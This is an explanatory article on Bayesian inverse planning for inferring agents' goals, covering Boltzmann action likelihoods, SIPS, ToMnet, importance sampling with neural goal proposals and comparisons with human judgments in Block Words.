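# Neural proposals in Bayesian inverse planning for inferring the goals of interacting agents

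## Inferring goals by inverting a model of planning

Bayesian inverse planning infers what an agent wants from what it does. The observer, who may be a person or a program, takes a set of goals the agent might have, works out how an agent with each goal would behave, and favours the goals that best explain the observed actions. Cognitive scientists proposed it as an account of how people infer one another's intentions. It could also let a software assistant or a robot recognise what somebody is trying to do and help. The method is slow because the observer has to redo the planning for every candidate goal, and there may be hundreds. If the agents are also inferring each other's goals, the observer has to do even more planning. Researchers have therefore built hybrids in which a trained neural network proposes a few goals and an explicit model of planning scores them.

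A maze experiment shows why an observer needs a model of planning. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 people animations of a dot moving towards one of three marked squares, A, B or C. A was in the upper right corner, B was in the lower right, and a wall rose from the bottom edge of the maze. In some animations the wall was solid and the dot went up and around it. This was essentially the shortest way to both A and B, so viewers rated the two about equally likely until the dot had passed the wall. They could then tell which one it was heading for from its first step up or down. In other animations the wall had a gap, and viewers rated B less likely from early in the same detour, because an agent heading for B would have gone straight through the gap.

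A rule based only on where the dot is heading does not capture this. Baker and colleagues tested such a rule, under which the goal is probably the object the dot last moved towards. It matched people's ratings well when the dot kept to a single shortest path, but inverse planning fitted them much better on more complicated paths.

### From a goal to a probability

The formal version models the maze as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of acting step by step. A state, s, is everything relevant about the situation at one moment, which here means the positions of the agent, the walls and the letters. An action, a, takes the world from one state to the next. A goal, g, is a condition the agent is trying to bring about, such as standing on A.

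A reward function gives the value of each state or action to the agent, and a goal determines one once actions have penalties. Until the agent reached its goal, Baker and colleagues penalized each step in proportion to its length (1 for a step up, down or sideways, √2 for a diagonal step) and standing still by 1, so the agent's best plan was to take the shortest route. A planner computes what an agent with a given goal and given beliefs would do. In the maze, the agent can see everything, so its beliefs are true and only its goal is unknown.

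Before watching, the observer has a prior, P(g), which is how probable each goal is to begin with. After watching T actions the observer has a posterior, the probabilities of the goals in the light of those actions. Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g) × … × P(a_T | s_T, g)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The observer works out the right-hand side for every goal and then divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities add up to one. The factors after the prior make up the action likelihood, the probability of the observed actions if the agent had that goal. This is where the planner comes in. A common choice for each factor is the Boltzmann, or softmax, rule:

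P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / (the sum of exp(β Q_g(s, a′)) over all available actions a′)

The planner supplies Q_g(s, a): the total reward an agent with goal g can expect if it takes action a in state s and does as well as it can from then on. When the only rewards are costs, that is minus the cost of the cheapest route to g that starts with a. (Some papers let Q stand for the cost itself and write exp(−βQ), which comes to the same thing.)

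The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks its best action. At zero, every action is equally likely, so the agent's behaviour gives no information about its goal. As β grows, the agent almost always picks the best action. An observer who assumes a high β can all but rule out the true goal after a single mistake by the agent. One who assumes a low β learns slowly, because almost any path is plausible under almost any goal.

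For example, take an open grid on which an agent can step north, south, east or west at a cost of 1. Goal A is three squares east and two north of the start, and goal B is three east and two south. Each goal has a prior probability of one half, and β is 1. A first step east begins a shortest route to either goal, at a total cost of 5. If the goal is A, a first step north also gives a total of 5, while a step south or west adds two moves, for a total of 7. The Boltzmann rule therefore gives the step east a probability of e⁻⁵ / (2e⁻⁵ + 2e⁻⁷), or about 0.44. By symmetry, the probability is the same if the goal is B, so after seeing this step the observer still gives each goal a probability of one half. The agent then goes north twice.

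| Action | Probability if the goal is A | Probability if the goal is B | Posterior of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| North | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| North | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.98 |

Each step north multiplies the odds on A by e to the power 2β, which is about 7.4 here. If β were 0.5, the factor would be only 2.7, and the first step north would raise the probability of A to 0.73. If β were 2, the same step would raise it to 0.98. The prior also matters. With the original β, an observer who gave A a prior probability of 0.2 would give it 0.65 after the first step north. Because β always multiplies a cost, doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β from one study means little in another that counts costs differently.

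The agent in this example has one goal and keeps it, but people seem to consider more possibilities when they infer goals. In two of the three experiments by Baker and colleagues, the model that best fitted people's judgments let agents change goals midway. In the third, the best-fitting model allowed for subgoals along the route. Each of these possibilities adds hypotheses for the observer to score.

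### Where the time goes

Exact inference scores every hypothesis in the space instead of a sample of them. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* that this takes on the order of G × B × T units of search, where G is the number of possible goals, B is the most search the planner may do at each step, and T is the number of observed steps. If B is 100, the value they fitted to human data, and T is 20, five goals require up to 10,000 units of search and 800 goals require up to 1.6 million.

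T is the length of time the observer watches. B stays small if the observer assumes that the agent does not think very hard before each move. G has no comparable limit. Goals are often combinations of smaller things, and G can grow exponentially with the number of those things, so even growth in proportion to G can be a problem. In Block Words, a game in which an onlooker guesses what word somebody is spelling with a stack of lettered blocks, nine to eleven blocks can spell anywhere from 150 to 800 English words. Outside the laboratory, the observer isn't given a list of possible goals, and when agents reason about each other, the number of hypotheses about one is multiplied by the number about the other.

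### Speed-ups that need no learning

The straightforward way to do inverse planning is to compute a complete policy for every goal before observing the agent, which means finding the best action in every state the agent might occupy. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by modeling an agent that searches for a while, acts on a partial plan, and searches again only when the plan runs out or the agent reaches a state the plan does not cover. An observer who assumes this model can postpone most of the planning until the agent's progress requires it.

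The Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) algorithm starts from a fixed, finite set of goals and keeps a collection of weighted particles. Each particle is a sampled hypothesis made up of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When a new observation arrives, SIPS extends only the plans that have run out, then scales each particle's weight by how well its plan predicted the observation. If a few particles end up with nearly all the weight, the algorithm resamples, which tends to copy the heavy particles and drop the light ones. An optional step can bring back a dropped goal, favouring goals that a rough distance estimate places close to the agent's current state. This step is a crude way of proposing goals, using a hand-written rule where later systems use a neural network.

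Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with the full-policy method in four small worlds. In Taxi, a cab carries a passenger across a grid. In Doors, Keys & Gems, an agent needs keys to reach the gem it wants. This version of Block Words had only five possible words. In Intrusion Detection, an attacker targets a set of servers. Accuracy in the table is the share of problems in which the true goal ranked first when the agent was three quarters of the way along its path.

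| World | Goals | States | Seconds per step, SIPS | Seconds per step, full policies | Accuracy, SIPS | Accuracy, full policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 125 | 2.55 | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | about 10⁵ | 0.86 | 154 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Block Words | 5 | about 10⁵ | 4.15 | 63.6 | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| Intrusion Detection | 20 | about 10³⁰ | 28.0 | 1,069 | 0.87 | 0.05 |

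SIPS is faster except in Taxi, which has only 125 states, so planning everything in advance takes less computation. The accuracy figures overstate SIPS's advantage, because the full-policy method's planning had not converged when it scored 0.33 with three goals and 0.05 with twenty, no better than guessing. The researchers also ran a version of the full-policy method that was given the agents' paths in advance, so it could concentrate its planning on the states that would matter. No real observer would have this information, but at the same point in the path, this version ranked the true goal first in 80, 96 and 100 per cent of problems in the three larger worlds, more often than SIPS in each.

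SIPS does better with agents who make mistakes. Suppose an agent sets off without a key it will need and has to go back for it. Under the Boltzmann rule, the backtracking can look like random noise, so the observer may keep favoring the wrong goal. A model in which agents plan a little at a time treats the backtracking as a change of plan. In a pilot with eight people, SIPS's inferences correlated with human ones at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the method with advance knowledge of the paths.

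*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the observer sees a single snapshot and no actions. To score a goal, the observer must average over all the paths to it that the agent could have taken through the observed spot. An earlier method simulated whole paths at random and discarded those that missed the spot. Even on a 7 × 7 grid, it used over 300,000 paths per goal. Chandra and colleagues borrowed a technique from computer graphics, where a renderer traces light backwards from the camera because most rays that leave a lamp never reach the camera. Their sampler starts at the observed spot and traces one path forward to the goal and another back into the past. It samples likely earlier states more often, then reweights the result so that this introduces no bias.

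Ten samples per goal were then enough for inferences of comparable quality. This holds better for the grids than for stacked blocks, where the ten-sample estimates were still 0.36 from the converged answer on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.99 for the old method with ten samples. The sampler still goes through the goals one at a time, which Chandra and colleagues list as a limitation.

When the list is short, a program can enumerate every possibility. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, studied a game in which a player hunts for a treasure chest and needs an amulet that only one of several wizards holds. The player can explore, or can pay to watch another character who may know which wizard has it. Their model of the player infers both which chest the other character is after and which wizard that character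 believes has the amulet. The program uses the machinery of SIPS but assigns exactly one particle to each pair of goal and belief, so it scores every pair without sampling. It also computes the posteriors beforehand and looks them up during play. This is feasible with at most three chests on a 12 × 11 map. The full model's predictions of how long people would watch correlated with their behaviour at 0.90 or better in all four experiments.

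Better use of hardware can also speed up inference. *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes memo, a programming language for models of people thinking about other people's thinking. It turns these models into operations on whole arrays of numbers, which suit modern hardware. The developers report speed-ups of 3,000 times or more on memo's PyPI page.

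These methods reduce the computation needed to check each goal, but the observer still has to check every goal on the list. SIPS ran with ten particles per goal in its speed tests, the snapshot sampler draws new samples for each goal, and enumeration scores every goal by definition.

### Learning to predict without a planner

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) replaces the planner with a neural network, ToMnet, which makes predictions without searching for a route. ToMnet trains on the recorded behaviour of many agents and then predicts a new agent's behaviour from a few examples. A character net turns each of the agent's past episodes into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds these vectors into one summary of how the agent tends to behave. A mental state net takes that summary and the current episode so far, and produces a second vector. A prediction net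 takes both vectors and the current state, and outputs probabilities for the next action and for which object the agent will end up taking, along with a map of where it is likely to go. Training adjusts all three nets together.

In one experiment, agents lived on 11 × 11 grids with random walls and four objects, and each agent had its own fixed preferences among the objects. ToMnet could predict what an agent would do on a new grid from a single past episode. The researchers then gave a fifth of the agents a large penalty for moving, so these agents generally took whatever was nearest. If an agent had made one long detour to a distant object, ToMnet now predicted that it would cross a new grid for the same object. If the agent had gone to the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would again take something close by rather than cross the grid for that object.

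A network is faster because one pass through it replaces G rounds of planning, which is partly why Rabinowitz and colleagues chose the design. The network also works without assuming that the agents are rational. Among agents that could see but had no memory, ToMnet separated two groups that the researchers had not known about, one following walls by the right-hand rule and the other by the left-hand rule. A planner built around shortest paths can only model such agents as noisy.

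ToMnet's predictions depend on the population of agents it was trained on. In a test with agents that moved at random, each network best predicted the kind of agent it had trained on. ToMnet can still generalize to some events it never saw in training. In another test, objects sometimes swapped places out of the agent's sight, and a ToMnet trained without such swaps still predicted that they would hardly affect the agent's next move. An inverse planner needs no training population, but it does need a model of the world and the costs of acting in it. If someone cuts a gap in the wall, it plans again.

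ToMnet also does not represent the goal explicitly, and nothing in its design requires it to infer a reward function. When the character summary had only two numbers, plotting it showed that agents clustered by favourite object. Harder tasks needed a longer summary, and its structure was difficult to see until the researchers added a penalty on how much information it could carry. The prediction of which object the agent will take resembles a posterior over goals, but it covers only the objects that training set up as possible answers. *ToMCAT* (2025) builds a close variant of ToMnet into agents that work in teams, averaging the episode vectors instead of summing them.

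Rabinowitz and colleagues describe their approach as amortizing inference, which means training a network in advance so that each later inference takes little computation. *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) similarly describes a substantial training phase followed by negligible computation for each new dataset. If training takes C units of computation, and each inference takes p units with a planner and n with the network, the network makes up for its training after C / (p − n) inferences. Training a network for a single puzzle is therefore wasteful, but it may be worthwhile for a program that watches people all day.

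The idea is older than ToMnet. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, did computation in advance to learn how to run a probabilistic model backwards, from observations to a likely explanation. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, argued that people also reuse earlier computation, unlike most inference algorithms, which are "memoryless" and start afresh with every question. In their experiment, subjects had to guess which officers in a chain of command would defect to the enemy. They answered a complex question faster when a simpler question contained in it had come first.

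Researchers use the word "amortized" loosely, as *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) points out. Under its stricter definition, an amortized method must approximate the answer for any new data directly, without more training or a further approximation algorithm. ToMnet's predictions fit that definition. A system in which a network suggests goals and a planner scores them does not, because only the suggestions are amortized and the planner must still run each time.

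Amortized networks also tend to work only for the model they were trained on. Ko and Domke (2026) observe in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* that a new family of models often requires retraining. Their network takes a description of the model as input along with the data, so one trained network can serve many models. It outputs bell-curve approximations, which suit continuous quantities better than a list of goals. Ko and Domke further improved its accuracy with importance sampling, drawing candidates from the network's approximation and reweighting them under the actual model.

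## How a planner corrects a learned guess

A recognition network is trained to map observations to a distribution over their hidden causes. Given a few of an agent's actions, it can suggest goals almost instantly, but its probabilities may be wrong. Importance sampling is a standard way to correct them. The observer draws some goals from the network's distribution, scores each with the planner, and divides each score by the probability the network gave that goal. With enough draws, the results approach the posterior that exact inference would give, and the planner only has to run for the goals that were drawn.

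### Weighting the draws

The network's distribution, q(g | actions), is the proposal distribution. The observer draws K goals from it and gives each one an importance weight:

w(g) = P(g) × P(actions | g) / q(g | actions)

The top of the fraction is the score that exact inference would give the goal. The division is needed because the network suggests some goals more often than others. In K draws, goal g comes up K × q(g | actions) times on average, so the average total weight on it is

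K × q(g | actions) × P(g) × P(actions | g) / q(g | actions) = K × P(g) × P(actions | g)

The q cancels, and each goal's total weight is on average proportional to its posterior probability. The observer then normalises by dividing every weight by the sum of all the weights.

Suppose there are three goals with equal priors, which cancel. The network strongly favours goal 1, but the planner's likelihood for the actions is eight times as high under goal 2. Ten draws from q match its proportions.

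| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability, q | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Action likelihood, from the planner | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Weight of each draw | 0.014 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Times drawn | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Total weight | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Estimated posterior | 9% | 73% | 18% |
| Estimate without dividing by q | 28% | 64% | 8% |

The estimate matches the exact posterior. Without the division, the observer treats the network's guess as extra evidence, even though that guess came from the same actions the planner scored.

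Real draws rarely match q's proportions exactly. Ten draws from this q miss goal 3 about 35 per cent of the time. If they split 8/2/0 across the three goals, the estimates are 12.5, 87.5 and 0 per cent.

When the hypotheses are just goals on a list, a program can avoid the division by keeping one copy of each sampled goal and scoring it as exact inference would. In the example, this gives the right answer once all three goals have been sampled. The division matters more when each hypothesis also contains something that rarely repeats exactly, such as a detailed plan or a belief about where another car is.

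Some proposal methods make q hard to calculate. In the open-ended version of Block Words, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a proposal that picks a tower of blocks at random and then completes it into a word, so the probability of proposing a word is a sum over all the towers it could have come from. They divided instead by the word's probability given the chosen tower, which produces the right weights on average.

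### When the estimate is reliable

*Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* (Naesseth, Lindsten and Schön, 2019) explains that the normalised estimates converge to the exact answer as the number of draws goes to infinity. This requires the proposal q to give nonzero probability to every goal that has nonzero posterior probability.

If q gives a goal zero probability, taking more draws does not help. If the network in the example had given the three goals probabilities of 0.8, 0 and 0.2, the estimates would settle at 33 per cent for goal 1 and 67 per cent for goal 3. No one could tell from those figures that goal 2, the most probable goal, was missing.

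A network that gives every goal at least a tiny probability meets the condition, but it can still miss the right goal if only a few goals are drawn. In one Block Words scenario, where the agent was spelling "chump", exact inference gave the word a noticeable probability by the tenth action. The version with two particles mostly failed to find it until the twelfth and last action, as did most of the human participants.

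The usual check on a set of draws is the effective sample size:

ESS = 1 / (the sum of the squared normalised weights)

The effective sample size estimates how many draws from the true posterior would be as informative as the K weighted draws. It equals K if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single draw has all the weight. In the worked example, the ten draws have an effective sample size of about 3.3, because the seven draws of goal 1 contribute very little.

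A low effective sample size is a useful warning, but a high one is only weak reassurance that the proposal has covered everything. If the network that leaves out goal 2 produces eight draws of goal 1 and two of goal 3, the effective sample size rises to 4.2, even though the estimate is much worse. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, point out that the formula depends only on the weights, not on the samples themselves. They also show that it rests on a chain of approximations, and conclude that it is hardly even a reasonable approximation of the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

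The warning has worked in astronomy. In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) trained a network to estimate the properties of colliding black holes from the gravitational waves they emit, then reweighted its samples using a physical model of the signal. For one collision, reweighting cut the average discrepancy with a slow reference method from 9.0 to 0.7 thousandths of a nat, a unit of information. Across 42 collisions, the median effective sample size was about 11 per cent of the draws with one signal model and 4 per cent with another that takes more computation. When the researchers gave the network a burst of detector noise containing no collision, the effective sample size fell to about 0.001 per cent.

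The weights correct the network's errors relative to the model used for scoring, but they can't correct errors in that model. If the planner assumes an agent knows about a shortcut and the agent does not, even perfect importance sampling will converge to the wrong posterior.

### Following the agent action by action

SIPS uses particle filtering, also called sequential Monte Carlo, to update its estimate after every action without starting again. It keeps the existing particles and multiplies each one's weight by the probability that particle assigned to the latest action.

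SIPS resamples because a few particles would otherwise soon hold nearly all the weight. Naesseth and colleagues illustrate this with a simple numerical example in which one of five particles has almost all the weight by the sixth step. Resampling draws a new set of particles from the old one in proportion to their weights, then makes all the weights equal. This adds some randomness, so a common rule is to resample only when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles.

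The worked example has an effective sample size of 3.3 out of 10, which is below that threshold. Resampling would reduce the particles for goal 1 from seven to about one and increase those for goal 2 from two to about seven. The effective sample size would then return to 10 whatever the new set contained, which is another of the defects that Elvira and colleagues list.

Extra copies of a particle are useful when it contains a plan as well as a goal, because each copy can continue with a different plan if the current one runs out. But resampling can remove a goal that is still plausible. Goal 1 has a posterior probability of 9 per cent, but ten independent draws leave it out 39 per cent of the time. Reweighting cannot restore it, since an agent's goal usually stays the same.

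The observer therefore needs a supply of new hypotheses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed the original SIPS algorithm to generate them in two ways. One is the step that can restore a dropped goal. The other keeps the goal but replaces part of the plan, starting near the point where the observed path diverged from the predicted one. In both cases, the algorithm accepts or rejects the replacement using a rule that accounts for how the replacement was proposed.

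The open-ended version of SIPS adds new goals after every action:

1. It draws N goals from a proposal that depends on the latest action and the current state.
2. It runs the planner for each new goal over all the actions so far, and computes the importance weight.
3. It updates the weights of the older particles for the latest action.
4. It resamples the combined set down to N and merges identical particles by adding their weights.

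Suppose someone has stacked I on N on K, and the proposal suggests "pink". They then put T on top of P. Someone spelling "pink" would have no reason to do this, so the weight of "pink" falls and resampling will probably remove it. The proposal alone might keep suggesting "pink", because the stack still spells "ink".

A goal added late takes more computation than one already in the set, because the planner has to go back over the earlier actions. In the worst case, total work grows with the square of the number of actions, although saving and reusing earlier calculations keeps it closer to proportional to that number in practice.

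In *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, Jha, Le and colleagues (2023) reran importance sampling at every step. They found that this worked better than particle filtering because their networks' proposals improved greatly as the networks received more of the agents' actions, so particles drawn early in an episode came from much poorer proposals.

### Training on simulated agents

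Training a recognition network seems to require examples labelled with the correct posterior, which is the very thing that is expensive to compute. Le, Baydin and Wood (2016), in *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming*, get around this by running the model forwards. For goal inference, the program draws a goal from the prior, has the planner act on it, and records the goal with the resulting actions. The network receives the actions and the training adjusts it to reduce

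−log q(the goal that produced them | actions)

Each training example has one correct goal, but the network learns a probability distribution over goals. If the same opening moves come from goal A in 60 per cent of simulations and from goal B in 40 per cent, the network minimises its average loss by giving the goals probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. These are the posterior probabilities, so the network can learn them without anyone calculating them first. The program can also generate new examples indefinitely, so the network has no fixed dataset to memorise.

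Le and colleagues call this inference compilation, because it resembles translating a program once so that it runs quickly afterwards. They tested it on Captchas, the images of distorted text that websites use to block bots. Their model generated these images by sampling letters, fonts and positions and adding noise. Once trained on about 16 million simulated images, the system took under 100 milliseconds to interpret each Captcha. An earlier method that started afresh on each image took minutes in their implementation.

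On simulated test images, their method read between 91 and 99.9 per cent correctly, depending on the style. On real images from Wikipedia and Facebook, it at first read less than 10 per cent correctly. The researchers had to adjust the model's assumptions about font size and noise several times to reach 81 per cent on Wikipedia's images and 42 per cent on Facebook's. They call this danger overfitting to the model, and recommend a model that is too broad over one that is narrow and wrong. A goal network trained entirely on simulated agents runs the same risk with people, who may take routes that the planner would almost never produce.

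### Which errors the training penalises

The loss used in inference compilation is equivalent to a measure of the gap between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p as the exact posterior, it is

KL(p‖q) = the sum over goals of p(g) × log(p(g) / q(g))

The average of KL(p‖q) over simulated observations equals the average of −log q plus a term that does not depend on the network, so reducing one average also reduces the other.

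The divergence is zero when q equals p, but it is not symmetric. KL(p‖q) weights each goal by its true posterior probability, so the penalty is large when the network assigns almost no probability to a plausible goal, and infinite when it assigns zero. KL(q‖p) instead weights each goal by the probability the network assigns it, so the penalty is small for missing a plausible goal and much larger for proposing an implausible one.

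For example, suppose the exact posterior gives goals A and B a probability of 0.495 each and goal C 0.01. One candidate network gives each goal one third, and another gives 0.98 to A and 0.01 each to B and C.

| Proposal | KL(p‖q) | KL(q‖p) | Chance that ten draws miss B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.36 | 0.91 | 2% |
| Almost all on A | 1.59 | 0.63 | 90% |

KL(p‖q) favours the even spread, while KL(q‖p) favours the network concentrated on A. The even spread is the better proposal, because the planner can quickly reject C but cannot score B if the network never proposes it. The review *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) describes the same pattern for approximate posteriors in general: minimising KL(p‖q) tends to make them too wide, and minimising KL(q‖p) tends to concentrate them on one peak.

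KL(p‖q) also determines how many draws the observer needs. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that under conditions that often hold, the number is roughly e to the power KL(p‖q). The estimate is unreliable with substantially fewer draws and likely to be accurate with substantially more. If the posterior is almost entirely on one goal g, the number is about 1 / q(g). Blind guessing among 800 goals therefore takes about 800 draws, as many as checking every goal. A network that gives the right goal a probability of 0.1 reduces this to about ten. These numbers are only a rough guide, since ten draws include the right goal 65 per cent of the time and thirty draws include it 96 per cent of the time.

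The choice of divergence matters less when the network is flexible. *On importance-weighted autoencoders* (2019) notes that a sufficiently flexible proposal can have nearly the same optimum under KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p). It also notes that training by KL(q‖p) can sometimes work better. KL(q‖p) also allows training directly on the planner's scores, without simulated examples.

Even minimizing KL(p‖q) can go wrong if the training estimates it badly. One method weights samples from the network being trained and uses them to improve that same network. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Inclusive KL Minimization in Amortized Variational Inference* (2024) warns that this can be circular, because a network that has stopped proposing some possibilities no longer generates the samples that would reveal the mistake. Drawing samples from the prior, as inference compilation does, avoids the circularity because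 the network plays no part in choosing the goals. But a goal that is rare in the prior is also rare in the training data, so the network may learn little about it.

### Other places for a network

A network can also replace the planner in computing the action likelihood, taking a state and a goal and outputting the probability of each action. The observer still has named goals, a prior, and a posterior computed by Bayes' rule, and can still see how much each action raised or lowered a goal's probability. However, the reason an action suits a goal is now hidden inside the network. Errors in the network's probabilities carry over into the posterior, and drawing more samples will not remove them. Scoring each goal takes less computation, but the number of goals stays the same, so the observer may still need a proposal.

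Having a network produce the whole posterior removes the scoring step. The network maps the actions to goal probabilities or, like ToMnet, to predictions of what the agent will do. If its outputs are labeled by goal, only those labels and their probabilities are explicit. There is no separate prior to change or action likelihood to examine.

When a network is used only as the proposal, the goals, prior, planner and scores all remain explicit. A poor network wastes draws or misses goals, but it does not change the score of any goal it proposes. A recognition network that outputs probabilities for goals can serve as the whole posterior, if the observer accepts its output as the answer, or as a proposal, if a planner reweights its draws.

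### When the training pays for itself

If scoring one goal takes c seconds, exact inference over G goals takes G × c. The hybrid takes n + K × c, where n is the time for one pass through the network and K is the number of goals drawn. It can take less, because repeated goals need only one planner run. If training takes C seconds, the hybrid breaks even after

C / ((G − K) × c − n)

inferences. Take 800 goals at one second each, ten draws, 100 hours of training, and a network pass too short to matter. Exact inference takes 800 seconds and the hybrid takes 10, so each inference saves 790. Training took 360,000 seconds, and the hybrid has made up for it after about 456 inferences.

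Drawing 100 goals instead of ten raises the break-even point only to about 514 inferences, so it makes sense to draw many goals when the list is long. With 20 goals and ten draws, each inference saves just ten seconds, and breaking even takes 36,000 inferences. Simulating the training data can also take a lot of computing. A planner that needs one second per episode would take about 185 days to generate the 16 million examples that Le and colleagues used for Captchas, although a goal network may need far fewer examples.

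A faster planner makes the training harder to justify. On a laptop, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured 7.31 seconds per observed action for exact inference in Block Words and 0.26 seconds for the open-ended version with ten particles. Drawing ten proposals without scoring them took 0.0008 seconds, so the open-ended version spent nearly all its time on planning. At those speeds, it would have to process about 51,000 observed actions to save 100 hours of training time over exact inference. Their proposal avoids most of that training time because it is a simple model of letter sequences fitted to word frequencies.

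These sums assume that a small K is enough. For a difficult simulated signal in *Simulation-based Inference for Gravitational Waves from Binary Neutron Stars* (2026), the network's estimate of the stars' masses differed from the reference answer by 0.355 bits, and reweighting reduced the difference to about 0.01 bits. But the effective sample size was only 0.2 per cent of the draws, so the correction used a million draws. Drawing them took 80 seconds, and reweighting them took about 12 hours of processor time.

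## Proposing goals for a single observed agent

Two systems combine proposals that take little compute with an explicit planner to infer which of several hundred possible goals a single agent has. Open-ended SIPS, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues presented to the Cognitive Science Society in 2024, guesses what word somebody is spelling with lettered blocks. *NOPA* (Neurally-guided Online Probabilistic Assistance), by Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), describes a helper that watches somebody do a chore in a simulated home, infers their goal and joins in. The main difference is that Open-ended SIPS divides out the proposer's bias toward certain goals once the planner has tested them, while NOPA leaves it in.

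### Completing a word from part of it

In Block Words, the finished tower spells a word from top to bottom. An observer who sees I on N on K can think of "pink" or "wink" without going through the dictionary. The proposer in open-ended SIPS works similarly. Most goals have parts, and some parts tend to occur together. For example, someone who has boiled a kettle may well be about to make tea. A model of which parts occur together can complete a goal from the part already achieved, in a time that hardly depends on how many goals there are.

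For words, the model is an n-gram, a table of how often runs of up to five letters occur. It is not a neural network, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a neural network could learn the same statistics. The rest of the algorithm would stay the same, because it only needs the proposer to supply goals and a usable probability for each.

The proposer also has to choose which partial word to complete, since there may be several towers on the table. It starts with the tower the agent has just added to, and compares that tower's probability under the n-gram with the probability of an equally tall tower of random blocks. If the tower is nine times as probable, the proposer completes it 90 per cent of the time. Otherwise, in case the agent moved the last block to reach something underneath, it tries to build a word with one of the uncovered blocks. If that also fails, it picks a tower at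 random, favouring the more word-like ones.

Suppose I, N and K already spell "ink", P stands alone, and T sits on top of W. The agent has just put I in place, so the proposer outputs "pink", which becomes one of the particles. The agent then lifts T off W and puts it on P. An agent spelling "pink" would now have to take T off again, whereas one spelling "wink" had to move T anyway, and putting it on P takes no more moves than putting it on the table.

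With a cost of 1 for each lift and each placement, and β at 1, the Boltzmann rule gives these probabilities:

| Action | Total cost if the goal is "pink" (cheapest option) | Probability | Total cost if the goal is "wink" (cheapest option) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift T off W | 4 (2) | 0.11 | 4 (4) | 0.79 |
| Put T on P | 5 (3) | 0.06 | 3 (3) | 0.44 |
| Both | | 0.006 | | 0.35 |

The program multiplies the weight of the "pink" particle by 0.11 and then by 0.06. Meanwhile, the proposer checks the newest tower, rejects "tp" as an unlikely piece of a word, moves to the block that T was covering, and proposes "wink". If the two words had equal priors and the earlier actions fit both equally well, "wink" is now about 55 times as probable as "pink". Resampling will almost certainly drop "pink".

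### Comparing the model with people

Earlier Block Words studies gave observers a list of five to twenty words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues told their 100 participants only that the word was English, had three to eight letters, and used the blocks on the screen. That left 145 to 807 possible words, depending on the scenario. Each participant watched eight of the 16 scenarios as animations that paused every few actions. At each pause they could type in new guesses and remove old ones, and they earned a bonus that shrank as their list grew. The researchers assigned a probability of 1/n to each of a participant's n guesses.

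The scenarios came in four kinds. In some, the agent stacked the word more or less directly, so completing the latest tower was enough to infer it. In others, as with "pink", some obvious completions would have made the agent's moves irrational. Garden-path scenarios opened with moves that seemed to spell one word but were preparation for another. The rest had long or uncommon targets, such as "wizard" and "banish".

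The researchers compared each model's probabilities with the participants' average using intersection over union. This measure adds up the smaller of the two probabilities for each word and divides the total by the sum of the larger ones. Identical distributions score 1, and distributions with no word in common score 0. A correlation would have given higher scores, because it also counts agreement on the hundreds of words that neither set of guesses includes.

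Open-ended SIPS scored between 0.33 and 0.36 depending on the number of particles, and scored highest with two. Exact inference scored 0.31, and the proposer alone scored 0.30 to 0.32. When the researchers repeatedly split the participants into random halves, the halves scored 0.44 against each other. A score of 0.35 means that two distributions share about 52 per cent of their probability, while 0.31 means about 47 per cent and 0.44 about 61 per cent.

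The tuning did not clearly favour the hybrid, since the researchers first chose the planner's settings and the prior to make exact inference resemble people's judgments, and only then tuned the proposer and the number of particles. But the hybrid's lead of 0.04 is small, and would be weak evidence if the models otherwise behaved alike. The scenarios with irrational alternatives are better evidence, because both the participants and open-ended SIPS were considerably more accurate in them than the proposer alone. That is hard to explain unless people were checking whether the actions made sense for the words they had in mind.

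People differ from exact inference on the garden paths. In one of them, participants and the two-particle model both still gave high weight to "atom" and "custom" after eight actions, because the opening moves had suggested those words. Exact inference is less prone to this because it never drops a word from consideration. With two particles, an old guess can stay until a better one happens to be proposed. Used alone, the proposer made a different mistake, following the latest block because it keeps no record of earlier guesses. People appeared to hold on to their guesses longer than the model did. With more particles, the model tends to avoid the garden path because it draws new words after every action. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that people may only look for new hypotheses some of the time.

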